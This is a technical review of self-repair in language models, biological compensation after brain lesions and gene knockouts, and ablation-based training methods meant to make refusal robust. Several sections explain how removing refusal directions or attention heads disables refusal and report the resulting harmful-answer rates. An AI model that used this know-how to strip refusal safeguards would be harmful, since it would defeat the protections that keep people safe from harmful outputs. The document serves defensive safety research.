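LayerNorm explains little of the backup behaviour in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the importance of the backup heads still grew about 80% as much as it did when normalisation could vary.

Rushing and Nanda call the other mechanism anti-erasure. Some MLP neurons partly cancel what earlier heads write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the head's net effect is 0.3. When the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit drops by only 0.3 and the calculation records 0.7 of repair.

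A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B's final layer, which has 11,008 neurons, the strongest compensating neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But which neurons compensate depends on the text. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda don't give the total share of compensation due to erasure neurons, because many other neurons shift slightly in both directions and the total would depend heavily on how one counts them.

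When an experimenter removes one part of a model, compensation by a backup can look identical to compensation by a released brake. In the table's example, both models start at a total of 3 and fall to 2 when they lose their main part.

| | Released brake | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions in the intact model | main part 3, brake −2, everything else 2 | main part 3, backup 0, everything else 0 |
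| Intact total | 3 | 3 |
| Main part removed | 2, because the brake falls to 0 | 2, because the backup rises to 2 |
| Only the other part removed | 5 | 3 |
| Both removed | 2 | 0 |

In both columns, removing a part worth 3 causes a loss of only 1, which counts as 2 units of repair. But only the model on the right has a second part that compensates for the removal, and only that model loses everything when both parts are removed. In the model on the left, the remaining 2 units were there from the start.

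### The case that repair is mostly a released brake

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that in much of what researchers have called self-repair, the parts that seem to compensate already respond to the main signal in the intact model, usually by opposing it. On this account, when ablation weakens the signal, the opposition weakens too, and the experimenter sees a rise in those parts' contribution.

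An ordinary ablation cannot test this because it compares only two states, with and without the part, so the researchers varied the signal gradually. They gave four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in a single fact, and asked whether each statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the verdict.

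They then set the core neuron to a series of values defined by each pair. Let *m* be the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. The activation at dose λ is

*a*(λ) = *m* − (λ/2)Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. At λ = −1 it takes the value from the partner statement.

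Every standard ablation corresponds to some dose, but often not the one the experimenter intends. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that *m* is 4 and Δ is −4. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −2, which doesn't just remove the signal but pushes the neuron well past its value on the false statement.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron or other component *r* contributed to the verdict. They found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

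*E*ᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Here ownᵣ is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and γᵣ is how strongly it responds to the core. A component with a negative γᵣ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γᵣ is a relay, which passes the signal on. On true statements, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an ownᵣ of −0.33 and a γᵣ of −0.73, so it contributes −1.06 in the intact model and −0.33 when the core is neutral. A researcher running an ablation study would measure an increase of 0.73 and might call the neuron a backup, although it works against the correct answer in both states.

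The researchers tested 81 components downstream of the core, and 68 responded reliably to it. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for the rest of the model, because the researchers picked the components for having weights that favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood.

To test the law, they fitted each line to the contributions at doses 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict those at ½ and −½. The typical error was about 9% of the component's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A component that switches on only once the signal disappears should have produced a bend instead.

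However, the new doses all lay between doses used for the fit, and interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the new responses better than the fitted line did. The test is therefore good evidence that these components respond gradually, but weaker evidence that the response is exactly linear. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and no longer follow the line.

Ahmad and colleagues also studied the name task in GPT-2 small, varying two of the three name movers and measuring ten later heads from the published circuit. Seven heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a head that Wang and colleagues had already found to push the correct name down. Five of the others, which the paper lists as backups, had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

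A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the core signal fades. Graded backups do this as well as brakes, so the slope does not make the backups brakes. According to Gong and colleagues, the eight backups together supported the right name before the removal and did so about three times as strongly afterwards. If a brake only stopped opposing the right name, its contribution would rise no higher than zero. GPT-2 small seems to have both kinds of compensation on this task, and the dose law describes how they respond but does not distinguish them.

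The law also leaves out a case that matters for safety, in which a part barely responds to the core in the intact model and activates only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that their results do not rule out such parts. Their evidence otherwise comes from one-word verdicts in four models and from ten heads in GPT-2 small.

### Where compensation runs out

Rushing and Nanda observed informally that models do not seem to compensate when heads that look back at the previous token are removed, or when induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, are removed. They suggest that tasks this basic may have dedicated heads. Repair is easier to explain for tasks that several heads could do, because the later heads have nothing left to do unless the first one is removed.

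In another case, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it continues a sentence with a living thing or an object. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, while a sentence about a bridge being flooded calls for something like a storm. In four models of up to 4 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small, they found a circuit that was both sufficient and necessary for this preference.

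The circuit was necessary, so the same small model that recovers from losing its name movers has no complete backup for it elsewhere. But the circuits were large, with 1.7% of the connections between components in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models. A circuit of that size may already contain parts that back each other up, so the result doesn't rule out compensation within the circuit.

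Compensation should be strongest where a model computes the same thing repeatedly. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro-2.6B, which passes its input through the same 48 layers four times. Each pass rebuilds the concepts the model is working with, so an experimenter who ablates a concept in one pass has to ablate it again in every remaining pass. Ordinary transformers don't loop, but Arditi and colleagues guard against the same problem by subtracting the refusal direction at every layer.

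Wang and Reid also report that removing a single direction had no effect in one of their tests, but removing ten did. They present this as a warning about null results. The single-direction test may have missed copies of the information in other directions, or the one direction may have carried too little of it.

### Is there self-repair in refusal?

Direct measurements of self-repair in refusal are hard to find. The closest experiments measure whether the model still refuses, but not how much each later part changes its contribution.

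The strongest hint comes from Prakash and colleagues, who found that many refusal features were inactive until others had been removed. This is hard to explain as features ceasing to oppose refusal, since a feature with zero activation opposes nothing in the intact model. It looks more like the dormant case that the dose law leaves open. However, sparse autoencoder features often have activation thresholds, so a gradual change in the residual stream could make one appear to switch on suddenly.

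Experiments that remove a single head or layer are harder to interpret. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that in Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, removing any single attention layer other than the first left refusal close to its original level on 16 prompts. Like the paper's result on Qwen2.5-1.5B, this does not by itself show that other parts compensated.

A model can also fall back on a different safe behaviour. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that removing 50 MLP neurons eliminated a model's standard refusal phrasing, but the model still warned that the request was harmful, even with 500 neurons removed. The researchers attribute the phrasing to safety training and the warnings to the model's original training on text. If they are right, the ablation uncovered an older behaviour. Refusals on suicide-related prompts became more decisive, apparently because some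 of the removed neurons had softened the wording.

That last result fits the idea of a brake on refusal, and other work has also found parts of models that oppose refusal. One is the head that Nguyen and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Removing 3% of these heads brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. The paper gives self-repair as one reason ablation alone does not work better, but it bases this on Rushing and Nanda's findings.

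If such heads oppose the refusal signal less when it weakens, they could produce partial recovery after a refusal direction is removed. Ahmad and colleagues propose this as a conjecture and present no evidence for it. One way to test it would be to weaken the refusal direction in steps and measure how strongly the opposing heads respond at each step.

The ablations in the previous section subtracted the refusal direction at every layer. This also removed whatever later parts wrote along it, so only compensation through other directions could have preserved refusal, and most of the chat models tested showed little or none. Removing a single head leaves the direction in place, so the remaining heads and MLPs can still write to it. If ordinary models do repair refusal, the repair therefore probably comes mainly from parts that share one direction, and an attack on that direction would disable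 them all.

Partial repair could still decide whether a model refuses. Studies of self-repair mostly measure the logit of a single next token, such as a name, a fact or a verdict, while a refusal either happens or does not. Suppose refusing leads complying by 3 logits, and removing a part would lower that lead by 4 without compensation, so the model would comply. If later parts restore 70% of the loss, the lead falls by only 1.2 and the model still refuses. With an initial lead of 1, the same repair would not be enough. A modest increase in the strength of refusal could therefore make a model look newly redundant, even if training had added no new backup.

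To show that ablation-based training creates backups, researchers would need to apply the same ablation before and after training and measure both how far the refusal logits fall and how often the model refuses.

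## What do lesions in brains and genes show about learned compensation?

Self-repair happens within one forward pass, so it can use only parts that the model already has. Ablation-based safety training relies on a slower kind of compensation, in which a system loses a part and then changes until it can work without it. Neuroscientists and geneticists have studied both kinds by silencing or destroying part of a brain, or disabling a gene, and following what happens over minutes, weeks or months. Their experiments show that living systems can acquire backups, but also that a behaviour can survive or return for other reasons.

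### Two hemispheres that hold the same plan

Mice preparing a movement show a clear case of immediate compensation. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) trained mice to feel a pole's position with their whiskers, wait 1.7 seconds, and then lick left or right to report it. During the wait, an area near the front of each hemisphere holds the decision.

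In earlier experiments on this area, researchers used light to silence one side, and its activity soon returned to the course it would have taken. But when they silenced both sides, the information about the coming movement did not return. An intact side therefore normally corrects a disturbed one, although each side could still hold the plan alone after the researchers cut the fibres joining the hemispheres.

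In the later study, silencing one side lowered the average share of correct licks only from 83.9% to 77.3%, but the effect varied widely between mice. In some, each hemisphere kept its decision while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also erased the decision in the right, and neither recovered. Training influenced this arrangement, since the dominant hemisphere switched when the pole was on the other side of the mouse.

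In normal trials, the researchers could predict the lick from activity in either hemisphere. The two signals agreed more closely in sessions where one hemisphere drove the other, and recovery was poorest in those same sessions. Two matching signals are therefore weak evidence that one can back up the other. Two matching refusal directions in a language model are likewise weak evidence of a backup.

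Chen and colleagues also trained artificial neural networks on the task. Some withstood the silencing of one half without being trained on it, but only under three conditions: connections between the halves started out weaker than those within them, training left the connections between the halves unchanged, and the units responded nonlinearly. Without these conditions, some networks learned the task but could not withstand the silencing. A transformer's shared residual stream does not divide the network into halves in this way.

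Robustness can also grow with practice. In *Emergence of robust persistent activity in premotor cortex across learning*, Wang, Abe and colleagues (2025) silenced one hemisphere while mice learned a similar task over several weeks. The decision signal in the other hemisphere was fragile at first but became steadily harder to disrupt. Ordinary learning may have produced this change, but the silencing during learning may also have trained the mice to withstand it.

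A part that becomes active after a loss does not always preserve the original behaviour. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues silenced hippocampal cells that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine. Previously quiet cells became active and formed an alternative map of the place, but the animals no longer preferred that place.

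### Brief silencing and permanent lesions

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) taught rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats with permanent lesions of the motor cortex can still do this when tested 5 to 10 days later. But performance collapsed when the researchers used a drug to briefly silence a much smaller part of the motor cortex. One rat that went through both procedures performed badly under the drug but normally ten days after a lesion of the same area. It had not practised in between, so relearning cannot explain the recovery.

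The team looked for the cause in zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. A brain area called Nif sends input to HVC, which controls the timing of the song. Silencing Nif with a drug made adult song resemble a young bird's babble. But birds with permanent Nif lesions sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later.

In four birds that had lost more than 80% of Nif on one side, recordings showed that HVC's spontaneous activity dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the song had returned to its earlier form.

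Otchy and colleagues think HVC still held the song but had lost an input that helped its neurons fire. In their simulation, the song recovered without any practice because neurons that fired too rarely became more excitable. This adjustment is an example of homeostasis, the tendency of a system to return to its usual level of activity. The researchers do not rule out other mechanisms.

A sharp drop after silencing therefore does not prove that the silenced part computes the behaviour, and a later recovery does not prove that another part has learned to replace it. Fine-tuning could likewise restore refusal without training a replacement. In the concentrated toy model from the first section, pathway A contributes 3, B contributes 0.5, and the model refuses at a total of 2. If a trainer removes A, the model could learn to raise B to 2 or lower the threshold to 0.5. Both changes restore refusal,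 but lowering the threshold adds no new pathway and leaves a smaller margin between harmful and harmless requests.

Behaviour can also recover more fully than the neural activity behind it. In another finch experiment, researchers blocked inhibitory neurons in HVC over a long period. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that the birds' song recovered although neuronal dynamics were only partly restored. A reviewer of a later version, *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, notes that the song recovered over several weeks without an area usually considered critical for vocal learning.

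Experimenters can show that a particular part has taken over by silencing it in recovered animals and comparing them with uninjured ones. *Optogenetically stimulating intact rat corticospinal tract post-stroke restores motor control* reports such a test in rats that had regained their grasp after a stroke. Some nerve fibres from the undamaged hemisphere had taken a new route to the affected side. Using light to silence the neurons that had sent out these fibres significantly impaired the recovered grasp, while the same kind of light did not disturb grasping in control rats. This result is much better evidence of an acquired backup than recovery alone.

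### Slow damage and staged lesions

The speed of damage seems to affect how well a brain compensates. *Molecular Foundations of Neuroplasticity in Brain Tumours* (2025) reports that the brain recruits distant areas much more efficiently in response to slow-growing tumours than to sudden injuries. According to *Pathological Neural Attractor Dynamics in Slowly Growing Gliomas* (2013), major cognitive deficits are uncommon when slow-growing gliomas, a type of brain tumour, first appear, but do occur with fast-growing ones.

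Comparing tumours does not isolate the effect of growth speed, however, because fast-growing gliomas also compress and destroy more of the surrounding tissue. The pattern also has exceptions. *The Effect of Right Temporal Lobe Gliomas on Left and Right Hemisphere* (2022) found the same changes in brain activity in three patients whose tumours included both low and high grades. It concludes that grade alone cannot predict how the brain will reorganise.

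Repeat operations give more direct evidence of change within one person. Surgeons can briefly disrupt small areas of the brain with electrical stimulation to find out which ones a function depends on. *Neuroplasticity*, a review of work on glioma patients, reports that some areas critical at the first operation were no longer critical at the second. Patients with larger tumours showed less change between operations, perhaps because their brains had compensated before the first one.

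Experimenters can also remove parts one at a time, allowing time for recovery in between. *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions* describes two macaques that had part of the left prefrontal cortex removed and, about seven months later, its counterpart on the right. Performance fell clearly after the second removal and recovered only weakly over the next 12 weeks. The long interval may have reduced the deficit, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because neither monkey lost both sides at once.

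Sometimes only a second loss reveals that a backup was compensating for the first. *Methods matter* (2018) gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently losing either one causes an animal only temporary difficulty, but losing both causes a lasting deficit.

### Genes that compensate for mutations but not knockdowns

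Geneticists can disable a gene permanently with a mutation, or they can leave it intact and temporarily reduce its product, which is called a knockdown. In zebrafish, knockdowns often use a synthetic molecule called a morpholino. The two methods can give very different results, and El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017) suggest in *Genetic compensation* that this may be because mutants can compensate for the lost gene. In a study of *egfl7*, a gene involved in blood vessel growth, mutant fish compensated but knockdown fish did not.

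According to *Genotype to Phenotype* (2021), that study, by Rossi and colleagues in 2015, tested whether toxic side effects of the morpholino caused the difference. The concern was reasonable, since *klf2a sh317 Mutant Zebrafish Do Not Recapitulate Morpholino-Induced Vascular and Haematopoietic Phenotypes* (2015) found no visible heart or blood-vessel abnormalities in fish with a mutation in another gene, although several knockdown studies had reported them. The paper suggests that side effects may explain some or all of the earlier findings.

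Giving a morpholino to fish that already have a mutation in the gene it knocks down can help test whether its damage comes from side effects, which should harm mutants and normal fish alike. In *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* (2019), mutant embryos given the morpholino grew significantly longer blood vessels than normal embryos given the same treatment, which fits the idea that the mutants had already compensated.

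*Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* (2018) found that mutating an actin gene in fish triggered compensation, while knocking down the gene did not. A related gene, which normally becomes less active in skeletal muscle as the fish develops, could make up for the missing protein when its activity rose.

According to *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* (2024), some mutations produce faulty RNA, and the process that destroys this RNA also activates related genes. The cell can therefore respond to the faulty RNA rather than to the loss of the protein's function. This response is not reliable, and in some cases researchers have found it in older fish but not in younger ones.

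### Copies, and different parts that do the same job

Biologists often use "redundancy" more narrowly than AI researchers do. *Networked buffering* (2010) reserves the word for identical parts with identical functions, such as a spare copy of a gene. Biologists use "degeneracy" for parts that differ in structure but can do the same job, though only under some conditions, such as the two eye-movement areas. The broader sense of "redundancy" used so far covers both.

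Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed a way to measure degeneracy in 1999. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, explain the calculation. An experimenter randomly perturbs groups of parts and measures the mutual information between each group and the system's output, which is how much knowing the state of the group reduces uncertainty about the output. For a system *X* with *n* parts and output *O*, the measure is

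*D* = Σₖ [average MI(*X*ᵏ; *O*) − (*k*/*n*) × MI(*X*; *O*)]

where *X*ᵏ is a group of *k* parts, the average covers all groups of that size, and *k* runs from 1 to *n*. The term after the minus sign is the information a group would carry if influence grew in proportion to its size. Degeneracy is high when small groups affect the output more than their size would suggest.

Suppose a system has two switches. A perturbed switch is on or off with equal probability, and an unperturbed one stays off.

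| Arrangement | Information from one switch | Information from both | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch rings its own bell | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 |
| Either switch rings a shared bell | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 0.59 |
| The bell needs both switches | 0 bits | 0.81 bits | −0.41 |

One switch backs up the other only when either can ring the shared bell, and only that arrangement has a positive score. But two identical switches would score the same as two with different designs, so an experimenter also has to examine how the switches work to tell copies from degenerate parts.

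The measure can also mislead. When Kocaoglu and Alexander cut connections in simulated gene networks, the degeneracy score rose, although damage should have lowered it. They suspected the cause was isolated units, whose unchanging activity looked like the steady output of a robust system. When they made every unit occasionally flip at random, the score fell with damage. A chat model that refuses everything could similarly look robust to ablation because its output never changes.

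Exact copies of a refusal mechanism share its weaknesses, while a degenerate backup, which detects harm differently, might catch a request that the first mechanism missed. But the backup may work for only some kinds of harmful request, so a test on a narrow set of prompts could overstate the protection.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

Staged lesions are the closest biological parallel to Coalson and Hong's repeated removal, in which training between rounds takes the place of recovery time. They make it plausible that a system can reorganise after each loss, but the macaque results show that recovery may be weak after a further loss.

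*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that when an animal recovers from a permanent lesion, either the lost area was never directly involved in the behaviour or another area compensated for it. An auditor faces the same two possibilities when removing a refusal direction doesn't change the model's behaviour.

Ablating part of a model after training is more like briefly silencing a brain area than destroying it, because later layers cannot readjust to the missing input as HVC did. The ablation may therefore make the removed part seem to compute more of the behaviour than it did.

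Training differs more from biological recovery. Brains can grow new connections and regulate their own activity, and they have no single loss function that an experimenter can write down. Fine-tuning can directly train a model to refuse without the missing part, but it may do so through any change that lowers the loss, including a lower threshold for refusing.

Ablation-based training also differs from a brain lesion because the trainer removes the part during training and restores it afterward. The trained model can therefore keep the old mechanism alongside a new one, whereas a lesioned brain has to replace what it lost. In the rats with strokes, silencing the rerouted neurons revealed the backup because the original pathway was damaged. In a trained model, the original mechanism could compensate when the backup is removed, so a comparable test would have to remove both.

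## How do the training methods work, and why should they produce backups?

Four published methods use ablation-based safety training. ReFAT and DeepRefusal remove one refusal direction, fail-closed alignment removes a growing set of directions, and attention head dropout switches off random attention heads. All four also train on harmless requests. Fail-closed alignment and attention head dropout are designed to create redundancy, while ReFAT and DeepRefusal are designed to produce a refusal mechanism that withstands attack, which doesn't require a backup.

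### ReFAT: a direction that follows the model

ReFAT, short for refusal feature adversarial training, is the method of Yu and colleagues. In ordinary adversarial training, the trainer searches for the change that would do most damage on each example, then teaches the model to withstand it. Let *H* be the model's activations on a harmful request, δ a change to them, and *z* the strength of the model's preference for refusing. The goal is

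max over the weights of [ min over δ of *z*(*H* + δ) ]

The inner search takes a lot of compute, so Yu and colleagues remove the refusal direction instead, arguing that this is close to the worst possible change. To test this, they injected the refusal direction and 99 random vectors of the same length into the residual stream and ranked all 100 by their effect on refusal. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the worst. The test is weak because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any direction that matters. It shows that the refusal direction is important but doesn't rule out that another direction matters more.

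Fine-tuning changes the model, and the refusal direction changes with it. Every four steps, ReFAT therefore draws 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests and computes a new difference in means at each layer. It removes these directions with probability *s* on each harmful example. The loss is

*L* = −*s* · E[log *p*(refusal | harmful request, directions removed)]
− (1 − *s*) · E[log *p*(refusal | harmful request)]
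− E[log *p*(helpful answer | harmless request)]

where E is the average over the training examples. The second term continues to train the intact refusal mechanism, and the third protects ordinary helpfulness.

When Yu and colleagues studied attacks, they removed the component by setting it to its average value on harmless prompts, because setting it to zero had degraded the model's performance. In training they set it to zero, because using the average took longer and brought little benefit.

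ReFAT does not store earlier directions. If refusal moves to a new direction, the next update targets that direction instead, and the model can use the old one again.

### DeepRefusal: one fixed direction, removed at random

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced DeepRefusal, which computes a single refusal direction before training and never updates it. They had tried recomputing the direction, but the new ones were unstable and often failed when tested by adding and removing them.

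The method decides at random where to remove the direction *r*. For each layer *l* it draws *Q*ₗ, and for each token *t* in that layer it draws *M*ₗₜ. Both equal 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The activation becomes

*h*′ = *h* − *Q*ₗ*M*ₗₜ *r*(*r*·*h*)

Xie and colleagues settled on *p* = 0.5. They remove the direction at a given layer and token only when both draws come up 1, which happens a quarter of the time. They draw separately for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

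The loss combines two kinds of examples, with α = 0.2:

*L* = −α log *p*(refusal | harmful request, start of a harmful answer)
− (1 − α) log *p*(target answer | request)

In the first kind of training example, the reply already contains 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to switch to refusing. The second kind covers ordinary refusals and helpful answers. The published algorithm randomly removes the direction in both kinds, so the model also practises answering harmless requests without it.

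Because the removal is partial, the model can meet the training objective by writing the old direction again. If we count only removals from the stream, what layer 17 of a 32-layer model writes along *r* reaches the end intact at about 1% of tokens (0.75¹⁶), while what the last layer writes survives at 75%. A model that repeated the old signal in its late layers would do well in training but would still fail if someone removed *r* everywhere.

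It remains unsettled whether it is better to fix the direction or recompute it during training. In Xie and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3-8B, removing the refusal direction after training produced harmful answers to 75.8% of requests when they had recomputed the direction during training, and 0.2% when they had fixed it. Yu and colleagues report 10.4% for ReFAT on the same model. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

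### Attention head dropout: half the heads at a time

Huang and colleagues remove parts of the network instead of a direction. On harmful examples, their method silences each attention head with probability 0.5 and doubles the output of the heads that remain, so the expected total stays the same. One draw covers every token in the batch. A model with 1,024 heads therefore has to refuse with about 512 of them, and a different set each time. On harmless examples, no heads drop out. The loss is

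*L* = −α E[log *p*(refusal | harmful request, half the heads silenced)]
− (1 − α) E[log *p*(original answer | harmless request)]

with α = 0.2. The refusals and the harmless answers both come from the model's own earlier output.

A small calculation shows why this favours spreading refusal across heads. Suppose *n* heads contribute equally to a lead of 3 logits for refusing over complying. If those are the only two options, the loss at a lead of *m* is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Dropout leaves the average lead at 3 for any *n*, but how much the lead varies depends on *n*.

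| Heads sharing the lead | Possible leads under dropout | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 6 | 0.348 |
| 4 | 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 or 6 | 0.115 |
| Very many | close to 3 | about 0.049 |

With a single head, half the draws leave no lead at all, and the large lead in the other half does not make up for it. Training therefore lowers the loss by spreading the lead across more heads. This also creates redundancy. If many heads shared a lead of 3 and half of them failed without any rescaling, a lead of about 1.5 would remain.

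However, all these heads may write along one refusal direction, which would remain a shared weak point. The dropout also skips the MLPs, so the model could lower its loss by moving more of the refusal computation into them.

### Fail-closed alignment: remove everything found so far

Each round of Coalson and Hong's method begins with a search for another refusal direction to add to the set that training removes. The search starts from the difference in means and improves it with Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient method.

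Directions in the set need not be perpendicular, so subtracting them in turn can fail. Take *r*₁ = (1, 0, 0), *r*₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation *h* = (2, 7, 6). Removing *r*₁ gives (0, 7, 6), and then removing *r*₂ gives (−3.36, 2.52, 6), which again has a component along *r*₁. Coalson and Hong avoid this by first computing perpendicular unit vectors that cover the same space as the directions in the set (their span). With these vectors as the columns of a matrix *Q*, the removal is

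*h*′ = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

In the example, the columns of *Q* are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and *h*′ is (0, 0, 6). The method applies this at every layer and token position, but only on harmful prompts. The loss for each round is

*L* = E[−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎, span removed)] + λ E[Σₜ KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*)]

The first average is over harmful requests *x* with refusals *y*, and the second is over harmless requests. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current model's next-token probabilities *p* have moved from the original model's, *p*₀, and is zero when they agree. Coalson and Hong use λ = 1. In Gemma2-2B, raising λ from 0 to 2 increased compliance with harmless requests from 40.8% to 94.5%.

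The refusals come from the original model, so each round teaches the model to produce its original refusals without its old directions. The final model may have had fewer than ten rounds of training, because Coalson and Hong save a version after each round and select the one with the lowest attack success rate on a separate set of prompts.

Their search has two weaknesses. First, it accepts a new direction, scaled to length 1, if the part outside the span of the earlier directions is longer than 0.00001. This makes the directions linearly independent, but a nearly exact copy of an earlier one would pass. Second, the paper describes each round as finding a direction whose removal disables refusal in the current model. A model with a working backup has no such single direction unless removing it disrupts both mechanisms, so if early rounds create a backup, later searches could have little to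 find. This could also explain why the last five directions in Llama3-8B were almost inactive, besides the nonlinear mechanisms that Coalson and Hong suspect.

### What the gradient can change

The argument that training must build something new rests on the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would alter the loss. The removal multiplies *h* by *P* = *I* − *QQ*ᵀ, where *I* leaves a vector unchanged, so later layers receive *Ph* in place of *h*. If *G* is the gradient with respect to *Ph*, the chain rule gives *PG* as the gradient with respect to *h*. Since *Q*ᵀ*P* = 0, this gradient has no component along any removed direction.

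For the direction *r* = (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the first section, suppose *G* = (1, 2, 0). Then *PG* = (0.64, 2, −0.48), and its dot product with *r* is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0.

A layer writes to the stream by multiplying its internal activations *a* by an output matrix *W*. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the matrix by

Δ*W* = −η(*PG*)*a*ᵀ

so *Q*ᵀΔ*W* = 0. The loss can neither strengthen nor weaken the weights that write along the removed directions. It can't change how later layers read those directions either, because they receive nothing along them. (This ignores the rescaling before each layer.) Any improvement has to come from the remaining dimensions, and there are plenty: ten directions take up only 0.24% of a stream with 4,096 dimensions.

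*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for a two-layer linear network and extends it to networks with a residual stream. If the trainer removes a direction at only one layer, the result applies only to the output matrix of the last block before the removal. Earlier blocks can still use the direction, and later ones can write it again, unless the trainer removes it everywhere, as in fail-closed alignment.

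A layer's output along *r* can still change when its weights are frozen, because it also depends on *a*, which changes as the model learns. In fail-closed alignment, harmless examples run without the removal, so the KL term can adjust the old weights. Adam, a common optimiser for fine-tuning, can also change them along *r* because it rescales the gradient of each weight separately. On its first step it could turn the gradient (0.64, 2, −0.48) into something close to (1, 1, −1), which has a component of −0.2 along *r*.

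The freeze also applies only partly to the other methods. ReFAT trains on some harmful examples without removing anything, DeepRefusal leaves the direction in place at most layers and tokens, and attention head dropout lets each head learn whenever it is active.

### How fast a replacement grows

Fel and colleagues also derive how quickly their linear network rebuilds a feature it has lost. Let *x* be the feature, *w* the output weights and δ the prediction error. The weights *W*ₓ that represent the feature change at the rate

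d*W*ₓ/d*t* = −(*Pw*) E[δ*x*]

On the right, *Pw* is the part of the output weights that survived the removal, and E[δ*x*] measures how well the lost feature would predict the model's new errors. Neither factor depends on how much of the new representation already exists, so rebuilding begins with the first step. For refusal, *x* would be the harmfulness of the request, and the new errors would be large if the model had stopped refusing.

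The replacement grows along *Pw*, a direction the network already uses for other features, whereas the original feature had a direction to itself. A new refusal signal in a language model might likewise overlap with something unrelated, which could make it harder to interpret.

The network can also recover by relying more on features that correlate with the lost one. In a simplified case with a correlation of 0.9, the correlated features temporarily take on about 40% of the lost weight. The network then shifts that weight back in a second phase, which is 19 times slower than the first. A short refusal-training run could likewise end while the model is still relying on alarming words or topics, which would increase over-refusal.

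Repeatedly removing a feature can push the model to encode it in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. If a trainer removes the difference in means at a layer, harmful and harmless requests have the same average activations there, and a linear classifier no longer has the signal it would normally use. But the information can survive in how activations vary together. Suppose two activations have the same sign on harmful requests, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and opposite signs on harmless ones. Both groups can average (0, 0), but the product of the two activations is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones.

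When Fel and colleagues recomputed the removed direction every 20 steps in a small residual network, the network developed a nonlinear code of this general kind. ReFAT's updates every four steps resemble that setup, but ReFAT removes directions at many layers, and a removal at one layer changes the averages at later ones.

### Why old directions have to stay removed

Suppose the original direction *r*₁ gives refusing a lead of 3 logits. The pressure to increase a lead of *m* is the slope of the loss from the dropout example, 1/(1 + eᵐ). The first round removes *r*₁, so the lead falls to 0 and the slope is 0.5. Suppose training then builds a second direction *r*₂ that also adds 3 logits to the lead.

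If the next round removed only *r*₂, the old direction would return and restore a lead of 3. The slope would be 0.047, and the model could refuse without learning much. Removing both directions brings the lead back to 0 and the slope to 0.5, so the training pressure to build another way to refuse is about ten times stronger.

Coalson and Hong also tested a version of their method that removes only the newest direction during training. Models trained this way still learned several directions that could trigger refusal. But when all ten directions were removed from Llama3-8B, the model trained with this version gave harmful answers to 97% of requests, compared with 1% for the full method. This fits the argument that the simpler version does not require the model to develop a mechanism outside the directions it has already used.

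### The opposite use of ablation

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which removes an unwanted concept during training so that the model learns its task without relying on that concept. Fail-closed alignment uses nearly the same operation, but in CAFT it would be a failure if the model rebuilt what was removed.

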